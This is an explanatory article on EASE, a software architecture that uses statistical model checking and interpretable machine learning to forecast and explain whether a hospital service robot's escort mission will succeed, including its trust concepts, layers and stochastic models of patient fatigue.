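# Architectures for dependable and explainable machine systems, and the role of statistical model checking

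## What trust, dependability and explanation mean when people work with machines

Architectures for dependable and explainable machine systems are software designs for machines that work alongside people, such as service robots that escort patients and carry equipment in a hospital. Such a design should give these people good grounds for expecting the machine to do its task, and show them why the task is likely to succeed or fail. The subject draws on formal verification (the mathematical analysis of whether a system meets its specification), machine learning and the psychology of trust in automation.

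One such design, EASE (exploration, analysis and explanation), came out of Politecnico di Milano and the University of Bergamo in 2023. Its developers simulate a mathematical model of a task many times to estimate the chance of success, a technique called statistical model checking, and then train a fast predictor on the results. Bersani, Camilli and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Human-Machine Teaming using Model Checking and Interpretable Machine Learning*, present it as a way to achieve "better trust" between people and machines. Whether it can do so depends largely on what trust means. Dependability and explanation also have technical senses.

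### People and machines as partners

The survey *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) defines human-machine teaming as a partnership in which people and machines pursue a shared objective by interacting and communicating. *Towards Better Trust in Human-Machine Teaming through Explainable Dependability* (Bersani, Camilli and colleagues) contrasts this with two older arrangements. A person "on the loop" supervises the machine from outside and can step in, like an operator who watches a fleet of delivery robots on a screen. A person "in the loop" gives the machine input it needs, such as which corridor is blocked.

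In a human-machine team, the person does part of the task. A patient following a robot down a corridor doesn't supervise it or give it data on request, but the task stops if the patient sits down to rest. When engineers assess the robot, they therefore also have to consider how fast people walk, how soon they tire and whether they follow the robot's prompts.

Researchers still use the terms for human-machine partnerships loosely. Chen and colleagues rate human-machine teaming as high in collaboration but only low to medium in machine autonomy, and they reserve "human-autonomy teaming" for partnerships with highly autonomous agents. Bersani and colleagues write about machines that typically make fully autonomous decisions, so by those definitions their work might belong under human-autonomy teaming. The label matters little here, since the shared task makes the problem hard.

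### The hospital mission

The EASE researchers illustrate and test their ideas on one story, which they took from earlier modelling work by Livia Lestingi and colleagues. It takes place in part of a hospital ward with an entrance, a waiting room, a store room for medical equipment and an analysis room where the doctor sees patients. A robot, a patient and a doctor go through four services in a fixed order:

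1. The robot meets the patient at the entrance and escorts them to the waiting room.
2. The robot goes to the doctor and follows the doctor to the store room, where they collect the equipment for the visit.
3. The robot follows the doctor to the analysis room, carrying the equipment.
4. The robot returns to the waiting room and escorts the patient to the analysis room.

The leader changes during the sequence, since the robot leads the patient but follows the doctor. A sequence like this, with a time limit that the designer chooses, is a *mission*, and it succeeds if all the services finish before the limit. Each service also has its own test. In the version that Bersani and colleagues describe, an escort succeeds only if the robot is close enough to both the destination and the patient, and the patient's fatigue is still below a maximum.

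The mission may go wrong because the robot is slow or short of charge, the doctor starts from the far end of a 50-metre-long floor area, or the patient is unsteady or ignores the robot. Speed, charge, position, steadiness and attention are all *factors*, meaning measurable things that may affect the mission and that people can interpret. A *configuration* gives every factor a value. Because speed, charge and position vary continuously, there are infinitely many configurations, and nobody can check them all in advance.

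### Trust and trustworthiness

Most work in this area starts from a definition in Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*. They define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent can be a person or a machine. Vulnerability matters because trust only comes up when someone has something to lose. For example, a frail patient depends on a robot to lead them the right way at a pace they can manage. Bersani and colleagues adopt this definition and concentrate on people's trust in machines, leaving a machine's trust in people for later work.

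Trust in this sense is an attitude, whereas reliance is a behaviour. Lee and See describe a process in which beliefs about the machine lead to an attitude, then to an intention and then to an action. Other factors can intervene, so trust does not always lead to reliance. A nurse may trust the robot completely and still walk the patient to the waiting room herself because summoning the robot takes too long. Anyone who looks only at what people do can therefore mistake haste or overwork for distrust. Some researchers instead define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, which is closer to an intention.

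Trustworthiness is a property of the machine. Miller (2022), in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*, follows Alon Jacovi and colleagues in tying it to a "contract", the behaviour that people expect of the machine in a given task, by law or by custom. A machine is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can fulfil that contract. A robot could therefore be trustworthy for carrying equipment but not for escorting an unsteady patient.

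Trust is *warranted* when the machine's trustworthiness causes it. A doctor who has watched the robot bring dozens of patients to the analysis room on time might therefore leave the next one in its care. That trust is warranted if the robot really can do the job again. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* had unwarranted trust in its automated navigation system. Lee and See recount that the system malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Distrust can also be misplaced. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and gave up benefits the automation could have brought.

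Under the causal condition in Miller's account, trust is warranted only if the machine's capability causes it. Suppose a doctor relies on a capable robot because it has a reassuring voice. The doctor would have trusted an incapable robot with the same voice, so the match between trust and capability is a coincidence and the trust is unwarranted.

Lee and See also describe how closely trust can match a machine's capability. *Calibration* is how well the level of trust matches capability. Overtrust exceeds what the machine can do, and distrust falls short of it. *Resolution* is how finely trust responds to differences in capability. If the robot's chance of success drops from 90% to 10% and the doctor's trust hardly changes, resolution is poor. Trust can also be more or less *specific*, depending on whether a person distinguishes between the machine's functions or trusts it as a whole. Well-placed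 trust in a hospital robot would need some of each, since the robot's chance of success varies between patients and between services.

### Dependability and how to check it

Dependability is computing's long-standing term for the machine's side of this relationship. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, has been the standard reference since 2004. It treats dependability as a generic concept that includes reliability, availability, safety, integrity and maintainability. *Dependability foundations*, a set of lecture slides built on the taxonomy, calls a system dependable when "reliance can justifiably be placed" on the service it provides to its users. A failure occurs when the system stops delivering that service.

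The word "justifiably" connects dependability to warranted trust, and that trust can be justified with numbers. In the slides' example, avionics designers worked to a target failure rate of 10⁻⁹. Avižienis and colleagues list fault forecasting as a means to dependability, along with fault prevention, tolerance and removal. Estimating a hospital mission's chance of success before the patient arrives is most naturally a kind of fault forecasting.

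The EASE researchers use the term much more narrowly. They call their robot dependable if it completes the mission within the time limit. This requirement is reasonable, but it omits much of what the taxonomy includes. For instance, it doesn't cover a collision with a visitor in the corridor, so a mission could satisfy it and still be unsafe.

Checking even this narrow requirement in advance takes a *formal model*, which is a description of the robot, its battery, the patient and the doctor exact enough for a computer to run. The modelled patient is either walking, which raises their fatigue, or standing, which lowers it. When the robot prompts them to move, they comply with a stated probability.

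A *property* is a precise statement that is either true or false of one run of the model. For the hospital mission it is

◇≤τ (s₁ ∧ s₂ ∧ s₃ ∧ s₄)

Here each s becomes true once the corresponding service has succeeded, ∧ means "and", and ◇≤τ means "at some moment within the first τ units of time". Because the model includes chance events, the same configuration can satisfy the property in one run and violate it in the next. Statistical model checking therefore estimates the probability that the property holds, giving an interval from p − ε to p + ε. The configuration counts as a success if the lower end of the interval exceeds a threshold, π, that the user sets.

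A *trained classifier* is a program that sorts new cases into classes after a learning procedure has fitted it to cases whose class is already known. In EASE, each case is a configuration, and its class is the model checker's result, success or failure. EASE uses a classifier because it is faster than model checking. Bersani and colleagues needed 436 seconds on average to check one configuration, and by then the patient in the corridor may have tired or wandered off. Their classifier took 72 microseconds, but it only predicts the model checker's result and can be wrong.

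### Explaining something to someone

Calling a system explainable is vague unless one specifies what it can explain and to whom. *Architecting Explainable Service Robots*, by Bersani, Camilli and colleagues, builds on a definition by M. A. Köhl and colleagues that specifies both. Under this definition, a system is explainable with respect to a phenomenon X, for a group of people G in a context C, if it can by some means produce an explanation that enables any member of G to understand X in C.

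The doctor and the system administrator in the ward need different explanations. The doctor wants to know what is tiring the patient, so the relevant context includes the walking speeds and the patient's age and health. It leaves out the settings of the robot's control software, which the doctor could not interpret. The administrator wants to know what affects the mission's chance of success, so the control settings belong in that explanation, such as how far the robot may get from a person before it stops and waits. Software may therefore be explainable to the administrator but not to the doctor. Under the definition, explainability also depends on whether people actually understand, which nobody can establish by inspecting the software alone.

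The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review of research, distinguishes explainability from *display transparency*, which gives people a real-time understanding of what a system is doing. Explanations give the logic or factors behind an action or recommendation, usually afterwards. According to the review, people generally cannot absorb extensive explanations when their workload is high. EASE explains a forecast while the mission is still running, so a busy doctor would need a very short explanation. A fuller one would better suit an administrator planning the next day's missions.

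### The case for having both

Bersani and colleagues call formal verification "essential, yet not conclusive". They argue that people need to know whether the mission will succeed and the main reasons why, in terms of factors they recognise. In one of their test cases, with a healthy elderly patient and a robot moving at 40 centimetres per second, the model checker estimated the chance of success at between 0 and 10%. A doctor with only that figure knows that the mission will probably fail, but not whether to charge the battery, find a different starting point or change something else. When the researchers raised the robot's speed to 85 centimetres per second and changed nothing else, the estimate rose to between 87 and 97%. The doctor could in principle have found this by trial and error with the model checker, at about seven minutes a try.

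An explanation without a guarantee can support a wrong prediction. When the researchers tried their classifier on about 500 new configurations, it predicted success for 13 of the 307 that the model checker had marked as failures. An explanation drawn from the classifier gives reasons for its prediction, whether or not the prediction is right. In those 13 cases, a doctor would have received reasons that might well have sounded sensible for the success of a mission that was going to fall short. Explanations can reduce the number of options to try, but because of such errors, Bersani and colleagues recommend that designers test any suggested change with statistical model checking before adopting it.

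Statistical model checking estimates how a model of the ward behaves, with a margin of error, so "guarantee" is a strong word for the result. If the real patient behaves differently from the modelled one, the doctor has much weaker grounds for relying on the estimate.

*I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right* (Israelsen, 2017) groups verification and explanation together as *assurances*, meaning any properties or behaviours of a machine that affect a user's trust. One example is reporting a plan's probability of success. Israelsen stresses that an assurance can lower trust as well as raise it. Lower trust is the right outcome for the slow robot, because a doctor who learns of its poor chances ought to stop relying on it until someone changes its speed.

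There is a good case that a doctor with a sound forecast and the reasons behind it is better equipped to decide what to do. EASE also rests on the hope that guarantees and explanations together will produce well-placed trust, which the 2023 papers assume but do not prove. Bersani and colleagues describe it as a "vision", and their open questions include whether Lee and See's definition of trust is general enough and how to measure the quality of an explanation. In the architecture paper, Bersani and colleagues did their own assessment of the explanations and acknowledged that real stakeholders might see them differently.

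The National Academies committee notes that explanations can raise trust even when they add no meaningful information. Miller argues that a rise in trust after an explanation means nothing unless researchers know how trustworthy the machine was to begin with. A good explanation should reduce trust in a machine that is worse than its user had assumed. "Better trust" could mean more trust or more accurate trust, and the EASE papers sometimes lean towards the first meaning, as when Bersani and colleagues object to opaque machines because opacity lowers trust. Accuracy is the more useful standard, and it makes the premise testable. Researchers could check whether doctors who receive both the forecast and the reasons rely on the robot when the mission is likely to succeed and make other arrangements when it isn't.

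## The layers of the architecture

EASE does the slow work of model checking before a mission starts and only fast work during the mission. Bersani and colleagues call their architecture "an initial sketch", and they added more detail later in 2023.

### One configuration from start to finish

In EASE, a person called the modeller first describes the ward in a small special-purpose language. The description covers the floor plan, the order of the services, the requirements, and the characteristics of the robot and the people, such as the slow robot's speed of 40 centimetres per second in the earlier test case. Much of it is close to English. For example, Bersani and colleagues write the first escort as "do robot_leader for patient with target waiting_room". The language can also describe closer contact, such as a robot feeding someone, and competition, as when a robot and a person both need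 the same resource in an emergency.

For each configuration, the ModelManager component combines the description with that configuration and automatically generates a separate instance of a formal model, in this case a network of stochastic hybrid automata (models that mix discrete states, continuous change and chance). The modeller doesn't have to write any automata by hand.

A component called the Sampler picks the configurations to check. Picking at random works well if successes and failures are about equally common, but if one of them is rare, random picks will seldom find it. In that case, Bersani and colleagues suggest a search method such as a genetic algorithm, which can steer towards configurations with an especially high or low estimated chance of success.

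Suppose the Sampler picks the slow robot. The statistical model checker returns its interval of 0 to 10%, so the configuration counts as a failure. A shared store called Knowledge keeps the model, the property and the result.

The classifier learns only from the label "success" or "failure", which loses some information. If the user had set the threshold at 90%, a configuration with an interval of 85 to 95% would count as a failure, just like the slow robot.

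Next, a component called the ClassifierAndExplainer trains the classifier on the stored results. The paper's example uses 800 of 1,000 configurations for training and the rest for validation. The robot can then start work.

During the mission, a Monitor collects the current values of the factors. The robot may be moving at 43 centimetres per second and the doctor may be starting from a different corner, so the model checker has probably never analysed this exact configuration. The classifier predicts the outcome from the configurations it was trained on. LIME, a method that probes the classifier with small variations of the current values, then ranks the factors behind the prediction. In one example, the predicted probability of failure was 99%. The patient's tendency to disobey the robot contributed most to this prediction, with a weight of 0.56, while the patient's age and health reduced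 the predicted risk, with a weight of −0.19.

The people on the ward see the prediction and the ranking. The system administrator can also use them to change the mission and start a new offline analysis.

### Three layers and three stages

The software has three layers. The top layer contains the ModelManager. The middle layer contains the Sampler, the model checker, the Knowledge store and the classifier. The bottom layer is the running team of people and robots.

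EASE also has three stages: modelling, then exploration and analysis, then prediction and explanation. The first two take place before the mission and the last during it. The stages don't correspond one-to-one with the layers. The middle layer samples and checks configurations before the mission, then predicts and explains during it. Exploration also needs the top layer, because the ModelManager has to generate a model for every configuration the Sampler picks. EASE trains the classifier offline, before the mission, and uses it online, during the mission.

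Layers can also be used to assign responsibility. *Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams* (2022) arranges people and machines in a chain of command with a human team leader at the top. Each unit may take a limited range of actions and must refer anything else upwards, so that an enquiry can trace every action to a responsible person. EASE's layers organise the analysis but don't specify who may stop a mission when the classifier predicts that it will fail.

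### Why the model checker runs offline

One reason to keep the model checker out of the live system is that the patient's condition can change before a result arrives. Another, from Bersani and colleagues, is that such heavy computation could interfere with a running mission.

Checking configurations takes considerable computing time. In the experiments for *Architecting Explainable Service Robots*, Bersani and colleagues needed about 6.5 days on an ordinary quad-core computer to check 600 configurations. Checking 800 took almost nine days, although the accuracy of the best predictors had levelled off at around 600. Training each predictor took less than three seconds.

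This arrangement gives up some rigour for speed, a trade-off that Bersani and colleagues say needs special attention. It also makes some changes much quicker to analyse than others. If the administrator wants to know the effect of a faster robot, the existing predictor can estimate it immediately, as long as the new speed is within the range that the Sampler covered. But a new sequence of services needs a new model and new training data. If that analysis takes as long as the first one, the administrator will wait most of a week.

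### The later component design

*Architecting Explainable Service Robots* turns the sketch into a more detailed design with two subsystems and a shared Knowledge repository. The Offline Mission Builder generates models, samples configurations, runs the model checker and trains predictors. The Online Mission Monitor collects live data and produces explanations.

The EASE sketch had a single classifier, which predicted whether the mission would succeed. The later design has a separate predictor for each thing that someone wants explained. One might predict success or failure, and another might predict the patient's fatigue as a percentage. The system then pairs each predictor with an explanation technique to form a component called an Explainer.

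Live data reaches the Explainers through a publish-subscribe system, in which senders post messages to named topics and every component that subscribes to a topic receives them. For example, a sensor posts the robot's speed to the robot's topic. The robot's Local Monitor receives the reading, cleans it or combines it with others, and posts the result to the topic of each explanation that needs it. The patient and the doctor have Local Monitors too, so an Explainer that subscribes to the fatigue topic has recent data about all three. The doctor consults the Explainer only when they want an explanation.

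Sensors can measure some of these factors, such as speed and battery charge, but not how inclined a patient is to ignore a robot. In *A Conceptual Framework for Explainability Requirements in Software-Intensive Systems*, Bersani, Camilli and colleagues suggest inferring this from how often people ignore instructions. A patient new to the ward has no such history, so someone would have to guess at first.

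The system also keeps an event log of every message that passes through the explanation topics. This pattern, called event sourcing, stores the whole sequence of changes rather than only the latest state. For example, if a patient arrives at the analysis room exhausted, the administrator can go back to the values from five minutes earlier and have the Explainer rebuild the explanation for that moment, or for a whole stretch of the mission.

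The log has limits as evidence of what happened. It contains the data that the Local Monitors passed on, which may not include the raw sensor readings, so a mistake in cleaning the data would carry over into the rebuilt explanation. Engineers would also need to keep old predictors, because an explanation rebuilt with a predictor retrained since the mission may differ from the one the doctor saw.

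### What to explain, to whom and in what context

Bersani and colleagues turn Köhl's definition of explainability into a record that the software can look up. Each explainability requirement R has three parts:

R = ⟨X, G, C⟩

X is what needs to be explained, and it must be something the model checker can estimate. G identifies the stakeholder who needs the explanation. C is the context, a non-empty set of factors that this stakeholder can interpret. The system then maps each requirement to a means, M, the technique that produces the explanation. If M is part of the system, the system is called self-explainable.

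The doctor's question about the patient's fatigue and the administrator's question about the mission's success each become one requirement. In the doctor's requirement, M is LIME, which explains one case at a time. In the administrator's, M is the partial dependence plot, a graph of how the average prediction changes as one or two factors vary.

The context also determines which factors the system uses to train the predictor. If the modeller leaves out a factor that matters, the explanation can't include it. The requirement has no field for an explanation's maximum length or deadline, and both would matter to a doctor during a visit.

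### The six levels of explainability

Bersani and colleagues define six levels, which they adapted from an earlier scheme for software that adapts itself:

1. *No explainability.* The system ignores anything that might need explaining.
2. *Recognition of explainability needs.* The system registers that a stakeholder needs an explanation and collects information about the context.
3. *Local explainability.* The system explains how the factors influence X in one specific situation.
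4. *Global explainability.* The system explains how changes in the factors influence X on average.
5. *Collective local explainability.* Several cooperating agents carry out the local process, and each has only a partial view of the context.
6. *Collective global explainability.* Several cooperating agents carry out the global process, again with partial views.

The doctor's scenario illustrates level 5. In one simulated mission, the predictor put the patient's fatigue at 79%. The patient's age contributed most, but the doctor's brisk walking speed and starting position also contributed, and the doctor could change both. Changing them lowered the predicted fatigue to 43%. The researchers argue for collecting factors from the whole team because data about the doctor alone would have left out the patient's age.

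The administrator's scenario illustrates level 6. The robot's controller uses two fatigue limits to decide when the robot should move and when it should stop. The average predicted chance of success rose almost linearly with the maximum limit in the plots, so the researchers recommend setting the maximum to 80% and the minimum to between 25 and 35%. The benefit looks modest, since the average ranged only from about 26 to 33% across the plotted settings.

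The aims in the two scenarios also conflict. The administrator's best setting is the maximum of 80%, the highest value the researchers tested, so it lets the patient become as tired as the tested range allows. The doctor wants an explanation in order to make the patient less tired. Each explanation may be right about its own X, but someone still has to decide how much fatigue is acceptable.

Level 5 isn't clearly better than level 4, although the numbering suggests a ranking. An explanation of one mission based on every agent's data and an explanation of average behaviour based on one agent's data answer different questions. Bersani and colleagues' conceptual framework instead has four levels, with single-agent and multiple-agent versions of both local and global explainability. This seems clearer because it treats the number of agents as a separate matter.

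A level describes the kind of explanation, not its quality. If the predictor wrongly forecasts success, an explanation of that forecast can still be at level 5. The conceptual framework therefore measures quality separately. The stakeholder chooses a minimum score, ε, and an explanation from means M is acceptable if its quality, Q(M), is at least ε. For instance, a nurse could rate a sample of explanations from 1 to 5 and require an average of at least 4. Alternatively, the system could compare several explainers' explanations of the same case and treat wide disagreement as a sign of low quality.

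Neither measure is enough by itself. The nurse may rate a clear but wrong explanation highly, and explainers trained on the same data may agree on the same mistake. Bersani and colleagues conclude that their design supports explainability "up to level six". They have good evidence that it can produce explanations of that form, but much less that the explanations help anyone, since they did the judging themselves.

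Some researchers wouldn't count the doctor's ranking as an explanation. Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde (2026), in *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems*, reviewed 105 studies and classed 24 as self-explainable. They excluded every method based on LIME because it only ranks the importance of features. In their view, an explanation of behaviour needs the important features, at least one reason and the steps that shaped the behaviour. The missing reason may do little harm here, because a doctor can easily work out why walking fast tires an elderly patient. It would matter more if the robot's settings interacted in a way nobody expected. Beyer and colleagues also found no standard way to evaluate self-explanation, so EASE isn't the only approach without an agreed quality measure.

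### Comparison with two other architectures

Many designs for self-adaptive software use the MAPE-K loop, in which the software monitors a system, analyses the data, plans a change and executes it, using a shared store of knowledge. The loop was meant for autonomous decisions and makes little provision for human partners. *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* (Cleland-Huang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) adds human work to every phase, using drones that search for people in emergencies as an example. The system monitors the operators' workload and response times as well as the drones. Operators analyse the situation on live displays, help with the planning and carry out some of the actions themselves.

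*Towards Self-Explainable Cyber-Physical Systems* (Blumreiter, Greenyer and colleagues, 2019) presents the MAB-EX loop, which keeps the first two phases, monitor and analyse, and replaces the others with build and explain. The analysis detects when someone needs an explanation, either because they ask or because the system is behaving unusually. The system then builds an explanation from a causal model of its own behaviour and puts it into a form that suits the recipient. Engineers can add this loop to a system that never adapts itself.

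Of these three designs, only EASE is built around formal verification. Before the mission, it estimates the probability of success for hundreds of configurations, although it doesn't verify the predictor that later replaces the model checker. Cleland-Huang and colleagues recommend rigorous safety analysis and testing, but their paper doesn't cover the details. The original MAB-EX design has no verification step. In *From Specification Models to Explanation Models*, Schwammberger and Klös (2022) propose extracting the explanation model from a model that engineers have already used to verify the system, such as one of a car's protocol for crossing a junction. The engineers would then hide details that the recipient doesn't need and add background knowledge, such as the traffic rule behind a variable. Schwammberger and Klös describe this process but don't implement it. The edited model would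 differ from the one the engineers had verified, so they would need to check that the explanations were still correct.

The three designs also explain different things. EASE explains a forecast, such as why this mission will probably fail. The drone system explains an adaptation. It fills in a template with the event, the response and the rationale, so an operator might read that a drone met mist and descended 8 metres because of limited visibility. MAB-EX explains what caused the system's behaviour. In the example given, a driver has to stop at roadworks even though the road ahead looks clear, and the system explains that other cars are coming through from the opposite side and that an emergency vehicle has priority. If the patient in the hospital asked why the robot had just stopped, the drone system's design or MAB-EX would be closer to an answer than EASE, which would rank the factors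 behind the mission's likely outcome.

During the mission, the 2023 version of EASE predicts and explains, and people decide what to do. Its 2026 successors, AdaptEASE and VAI, can change the mission themselves. Like the 2023 version of EASE, MAB-EX doesn't change the system's plans, but it can learn. It can't immediately explain an event that its causal model doesn't cover, but it may be able to once an expert or a learning algorithm has updated the model.

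The drone system goes furthest in sharing decisions. When a drone detects what may be a drowning person but its reliability score is low, it asks an operator to confirm the sighting. If the operator doesn't reply within a set time, the decision goes back to the drone. Shared control can also lead to conflicting commands. Cleland-Huang and colleagues give the example of a drone over a river whose sensors misread reflected sunlight, which triggers an automatic landing. The operator orders it to climb, but the autonomous software takes over again and the cycle repeats. They compare this with the crashes of Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, where automated software kept pushing the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it. Their simplest remedy is to detect the cycle and restrict the drone's autonomy until the operator restores it. This should prevent the drone from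 landing in the river if the operator has time to fly it.

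## Modelling robots and people as random processes

EASE derives every prediction and explanation from the network of stochastic hybrid automata that the ModelManager generates for each configuration. EASE's developers adopted these automata from earlier work. *Specification, stochastic modeling and analysis of interactive service robotic applications* (Lestingi, Zerla and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest description of them.

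### The parts of an automaton

An automaton is a model that is always in one of a finite number of modes and moves between them according to fixed rules. Researchers call these modes *locations*, but they are not places in the ward.

Lestingi and colleagues introduce the idea with a heated room and its thermostat. The thermostat has two locations, on and off. The room has three: "cool" when the heating is off, "high" when the heating is on and the window is closed, and "low" when the heating is on and the window is open. In each location, a differential equation gives the rate at which the temperature T changes:

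- cool: dT/dt = −T/R
- high and low: dT/dt = θ − T/R

R is a constant, and θ depends on how strongly the room heats up. For example, if R is 10 and θ is 3, the room warms towards 30 degrees. If the open window reduces θ to 2, it only warms towards 20.

A *hybrid* automaton combines continuous change like this with sudden jumps between locations. Each possible jump is an *edge*. An edge may have a *guard*, a condition that must hold before the jump can happen, and *updates*, which change variables when it does. A location may have an *invariant*, a condition that must hold for as long as the automaton stays there. For example, the thermostat can stay off only while the temperature is above a lower limit, so it has to switch on when the room cools to that limit.

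Automata coordinate through *channels*. When the thermostat switches on, it sends an event, `on!`. The room has an edge with the matching label, `on?`, so both automata change location at the same instant. An event has one sender but can have several receivers, or none.

The automaton is *stochastic* because some of its behaviour is random. When the heating comes on, the room moves to "high" or "low" with fixed probabilities, since the window may be closed or open. The automaton then draws θ from a normal distribution whose mean depends on the location it has entered. The waiting time before a jump can also be random. It follows a uniform distribution if there is a latest moment at which the automaton may jump, and an exponential distribution otherwise.

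The formal definition that Lestingi and colleagues give has ten parts:

⟨L, l₀, W, F, I, C, E, D, μ, P⟩

Seven of these parts make up an ordinary hybrid automaton:

- L is the set of locations, and l₀ is the one where the automaton starts.
- W is the set of variables, including clocks and constants.
- F gives the equations that apply in each location.
- I gives the invariants.
- C is the set of channels.
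- E is the set of edges, each with its guard, event and updates.

The remaining parts add chance:

- D gives the distribution of a random parameter such as θ.
- μ gives the distribution of waiting times.
- P gives the probabilities of the edges that leave a location.

To simulate a network, the software draws a waiting time for every automaton and picks the shortest. It lets all the variables change for that long. The automaton with the shortest wait then jumps, together with any automata that receive its event. The software then repeats the process with new waiting times. One complete simulation is called a run.

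### The five automata in the ward

The hospital mission has separate automata for the patient, the doctor, the robot, the battery and the *orchestrator*, which controls the robot. The patient and the doctor send the orchestrator their position and fatigue, the robot sends its position, and the battery sends its charge. The orchestrator tells the robot when to move and the battery when to recharge. It also tells people when to start or stop walking, but they may ignore it.

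These readings arrive at fixed intervals and with small random delays, so the orchestrator acts on slightly old information. Reading fatigue requires the patient to wear a sensor, such as one that records electrical activity in the muscles.

The robot can be idle, accelerating, moving at full speed, turning or slowing down. The battery can be discharging, recharging or dead. An earlier version of the model, in *Formal Verification of Human-Robot Interaction in Healthcare Scenarios* by Lestingi, Askarpour and colleagues, used an exponential curve for the battery. But a real robot stops moving well before its battery is empty, so the 2023 version uses a cubic curve that covers only the working range. The researchers fitted the curve to three full charging cycles of a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot whose battery counts as full at about 12.4 volts and empty at about 11.0 volts.

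During an escort, the orchestrator starts the robot when the patient is close enough and not too tired, and the battery has enough charge. It stops the robot if the patient falls too far behind or becomes too tired, or if the charge runs low. The fatigue limits in these rules are the two settings the administrator adjusted in the earlier example.

When the doctor leads, the robot moves if the doctor's position has changed since the last reading and stops if it hasn't. The doctor decides when to set off, and the orchestrator only tells the doctor to stop if they are too tired. The service is complete when the doctor is near the destination and the robot is near the doctor. "Near" means within the distance the doctor walks between two readings, which is one metre if the doctor walks at one metre per second and there is a reading every second.

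Apart from the message delays, all the randomness in the network comes from the people. The robot, the battery and the orchestrator always respond the same way to the same inputs. If a configuration succeeds in one run and fails in the next, it is almost always because someone stopped at a bad moment, ignored a command or tired unusually fast. Lestingi and colleagues chose this because they wanted to analyse the course of the mission, not the hardware, so the estimated chance of success doesn't account for hardware faults such as a jammed wheel.

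### Obedience and "free will"

The patient's automaton has two main locations, standing and walking. A third represents complete exhaustion, which ends the mission in failure.

If the patient is standing and the orchestrator tells them to walk, they obey with a fixed probability, provided their fatigue is below a maximum. Otherwise they stay where they are. The same probability applies to a command to stop. Bersani and colleagues set it at 0.99 for a "focused" patient and 0.95 for a "nominal" one. The difference adds up over a mission. A focused patient has about a 90% chance of obeying ten commands in a row, and a nominal patient about 60%.

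The paper doesn't give the value for an "inattentive" patient, so a hospital cannot tell how disobedient a patient must be to count as inattentive. This matters because the patient's tendency to disobey was the main reason for the predicted failure in the earlier example.

The patient can also start or stop without any command. At each sensor reading, the model draws a random number, and the patient switches between standing and walking if the number reaches a threshold. If the chance of switching is 2% per reading and the sensors take a reading every second, the probability that the patient walks for a whole minute without stopping is 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30%. Because the model draws a number at each reading, doubling the reading rate would make the simulated patient stop about twice as often, unless the threshold also changed.

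Lestingi and colleagues call all of this "free will", but it is closer to a series of independent random events. A patient who has just ignored a command is no more likely to ignore the next one. To keep the model simple, they let people choose only when to start or stop, not which way to go.

### Fatigue and recovery

Fatigue, F, runs from 0 for a fully rested patient to 1 for an exhausted one. It can be read as the share of a muscle's motor units that are tired. It follows one curve while the patient walks and another while they stand:

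- walking: F(t) = 1 − (1 − F₀)e^(−λt)
- standing: F(t) = F₀e^(−ρt)

Here t is the time since the patient last started or stopped walking, and F₀ is their fatigue at that moment. The model draws a new fatigue rate λ from a normal distribution whenever the patient starts walking, and a new recovery rate ρ whenever they stop, so a patient can tire faster on the second stretch of a walk than on the first. The means and variances depend on the patient's age and health.

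The papers don't give the means and variances, but one can estimate a typical rate, λ, from the results of Lestingi and colleagues. For an elderly, sick person, the model gave an average maximum fatigue of 0.145 within 33 seconds. If the person was walking the whole time, λ was about 0.0047 per second.

Suppose such a patient, fully rested and with a nominal free-will profile, follows the robot at 40 centimetres per second:

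1. The orchestrator tells the patient to walk, and they obey, which had a probability of 95%. They walk for 60 seconds and cover 24 metres. Their fatigue rises to 1 − e^(−0.0047 × 60), or about 0.25.
2. The patient stops of their own accord and stands for 30 seconds. If ρ is also 0.0047, an assumption made only for this example, their fatigue falls to 0.25 × e^(−0.0047 × 30), or about 0.21.
3. The patient sets off again and walks another 12 metres in 30 seconds. This time the model happens to draw a higher λ of 0.006. Their fatigue rises to 1 − (1 − 0.21) × e^(−0.006 × 30), or about 0.34. With the original rate, it would have reached 0.32.

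The patient is still well below 0.6, the level at which the orchestrator in Lestingi and colleagues' experiments advised people to rest. At the original rate, the patient would reach 0.6 after about 195 seconds of continuous walking, or 78 metres.

The equations don't include walking speed, so a patient in this example who hurried through the first 24 metres at 80 centimetres per second would arrive with a fatigue of only 0.13, about half as much. For a frail person, hurrying seems more likely to increase fatigue. The walking curve also approaches 1 but never reaches it, so apart from rounding in the computer's arithmetic, a patient can't become completely exhausted in this model. The limits below 1 therefore matter much more than the exhaustion location.

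### Where the fatigue rates come from

The shape of the two curves comes from S. Konz's research on work and rest. Lestingi and colleagues justify the random rates by citing experiments in which a normal distribution fitted the differences between people well, and a study in which the same person's rate varied from one effort to the next.

Bersani and colleagues cite two studies for the effects of age and health. H. G. Kang and J. B. Dingwell examined how leg muscle signals during treadmill walking change with age. M. Paneroni and colleagues examined muscle strength and physical performance in patients recovering from COVID-19 pneumonia. Neither study was about patients following a robot through a ward, and the papers don't explain how the findings were converted into rates for people like the one in the example.

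The choice of profile makes a large difference to predicted fatigue. In Lestingi and colleagues' results, a young, healthy person reached an average maximum of about 0.02 within 75 seconds, while an elderly, sick person reached 0.20 within 50 seconds. A nurse who picked the wrong profile would therefore get a very different forecast for the patient.

### The factors

EASE varies seven factors in the hospital mission:

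| Factor | Agent | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Free-will profile | Patient | focused, nominal, inattentive |
| Health status | Patient | healthy, sick, unsteady |
| Age group | Patient | young, elderly |
| Starting position, x | Doctor | 0 to 50 m |
| Starting position, y | Doctor | 0 to 8 m |
| Speed | Robot | 30 to 100 cm/s |
| Battery charge | Robot | 11.1 to 12.4 V |

The patient's three factors have 18 possible combinations, and the other four factors vary continuously. The lowest battery value, 11.1 volts, is about 7% of the usable charge on the TurtleBot3's scale.

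Some of the labels suggest more than the model contains. In the published description, health status affects only how quickly the patient tires and recovers, so an "unsteady" patient never stumbles or falls. If an explanation listed unsteadiness as the main risk, a doctor might reasonably think of a fall and offer the patient an arm, although the forecast was about fatigue.

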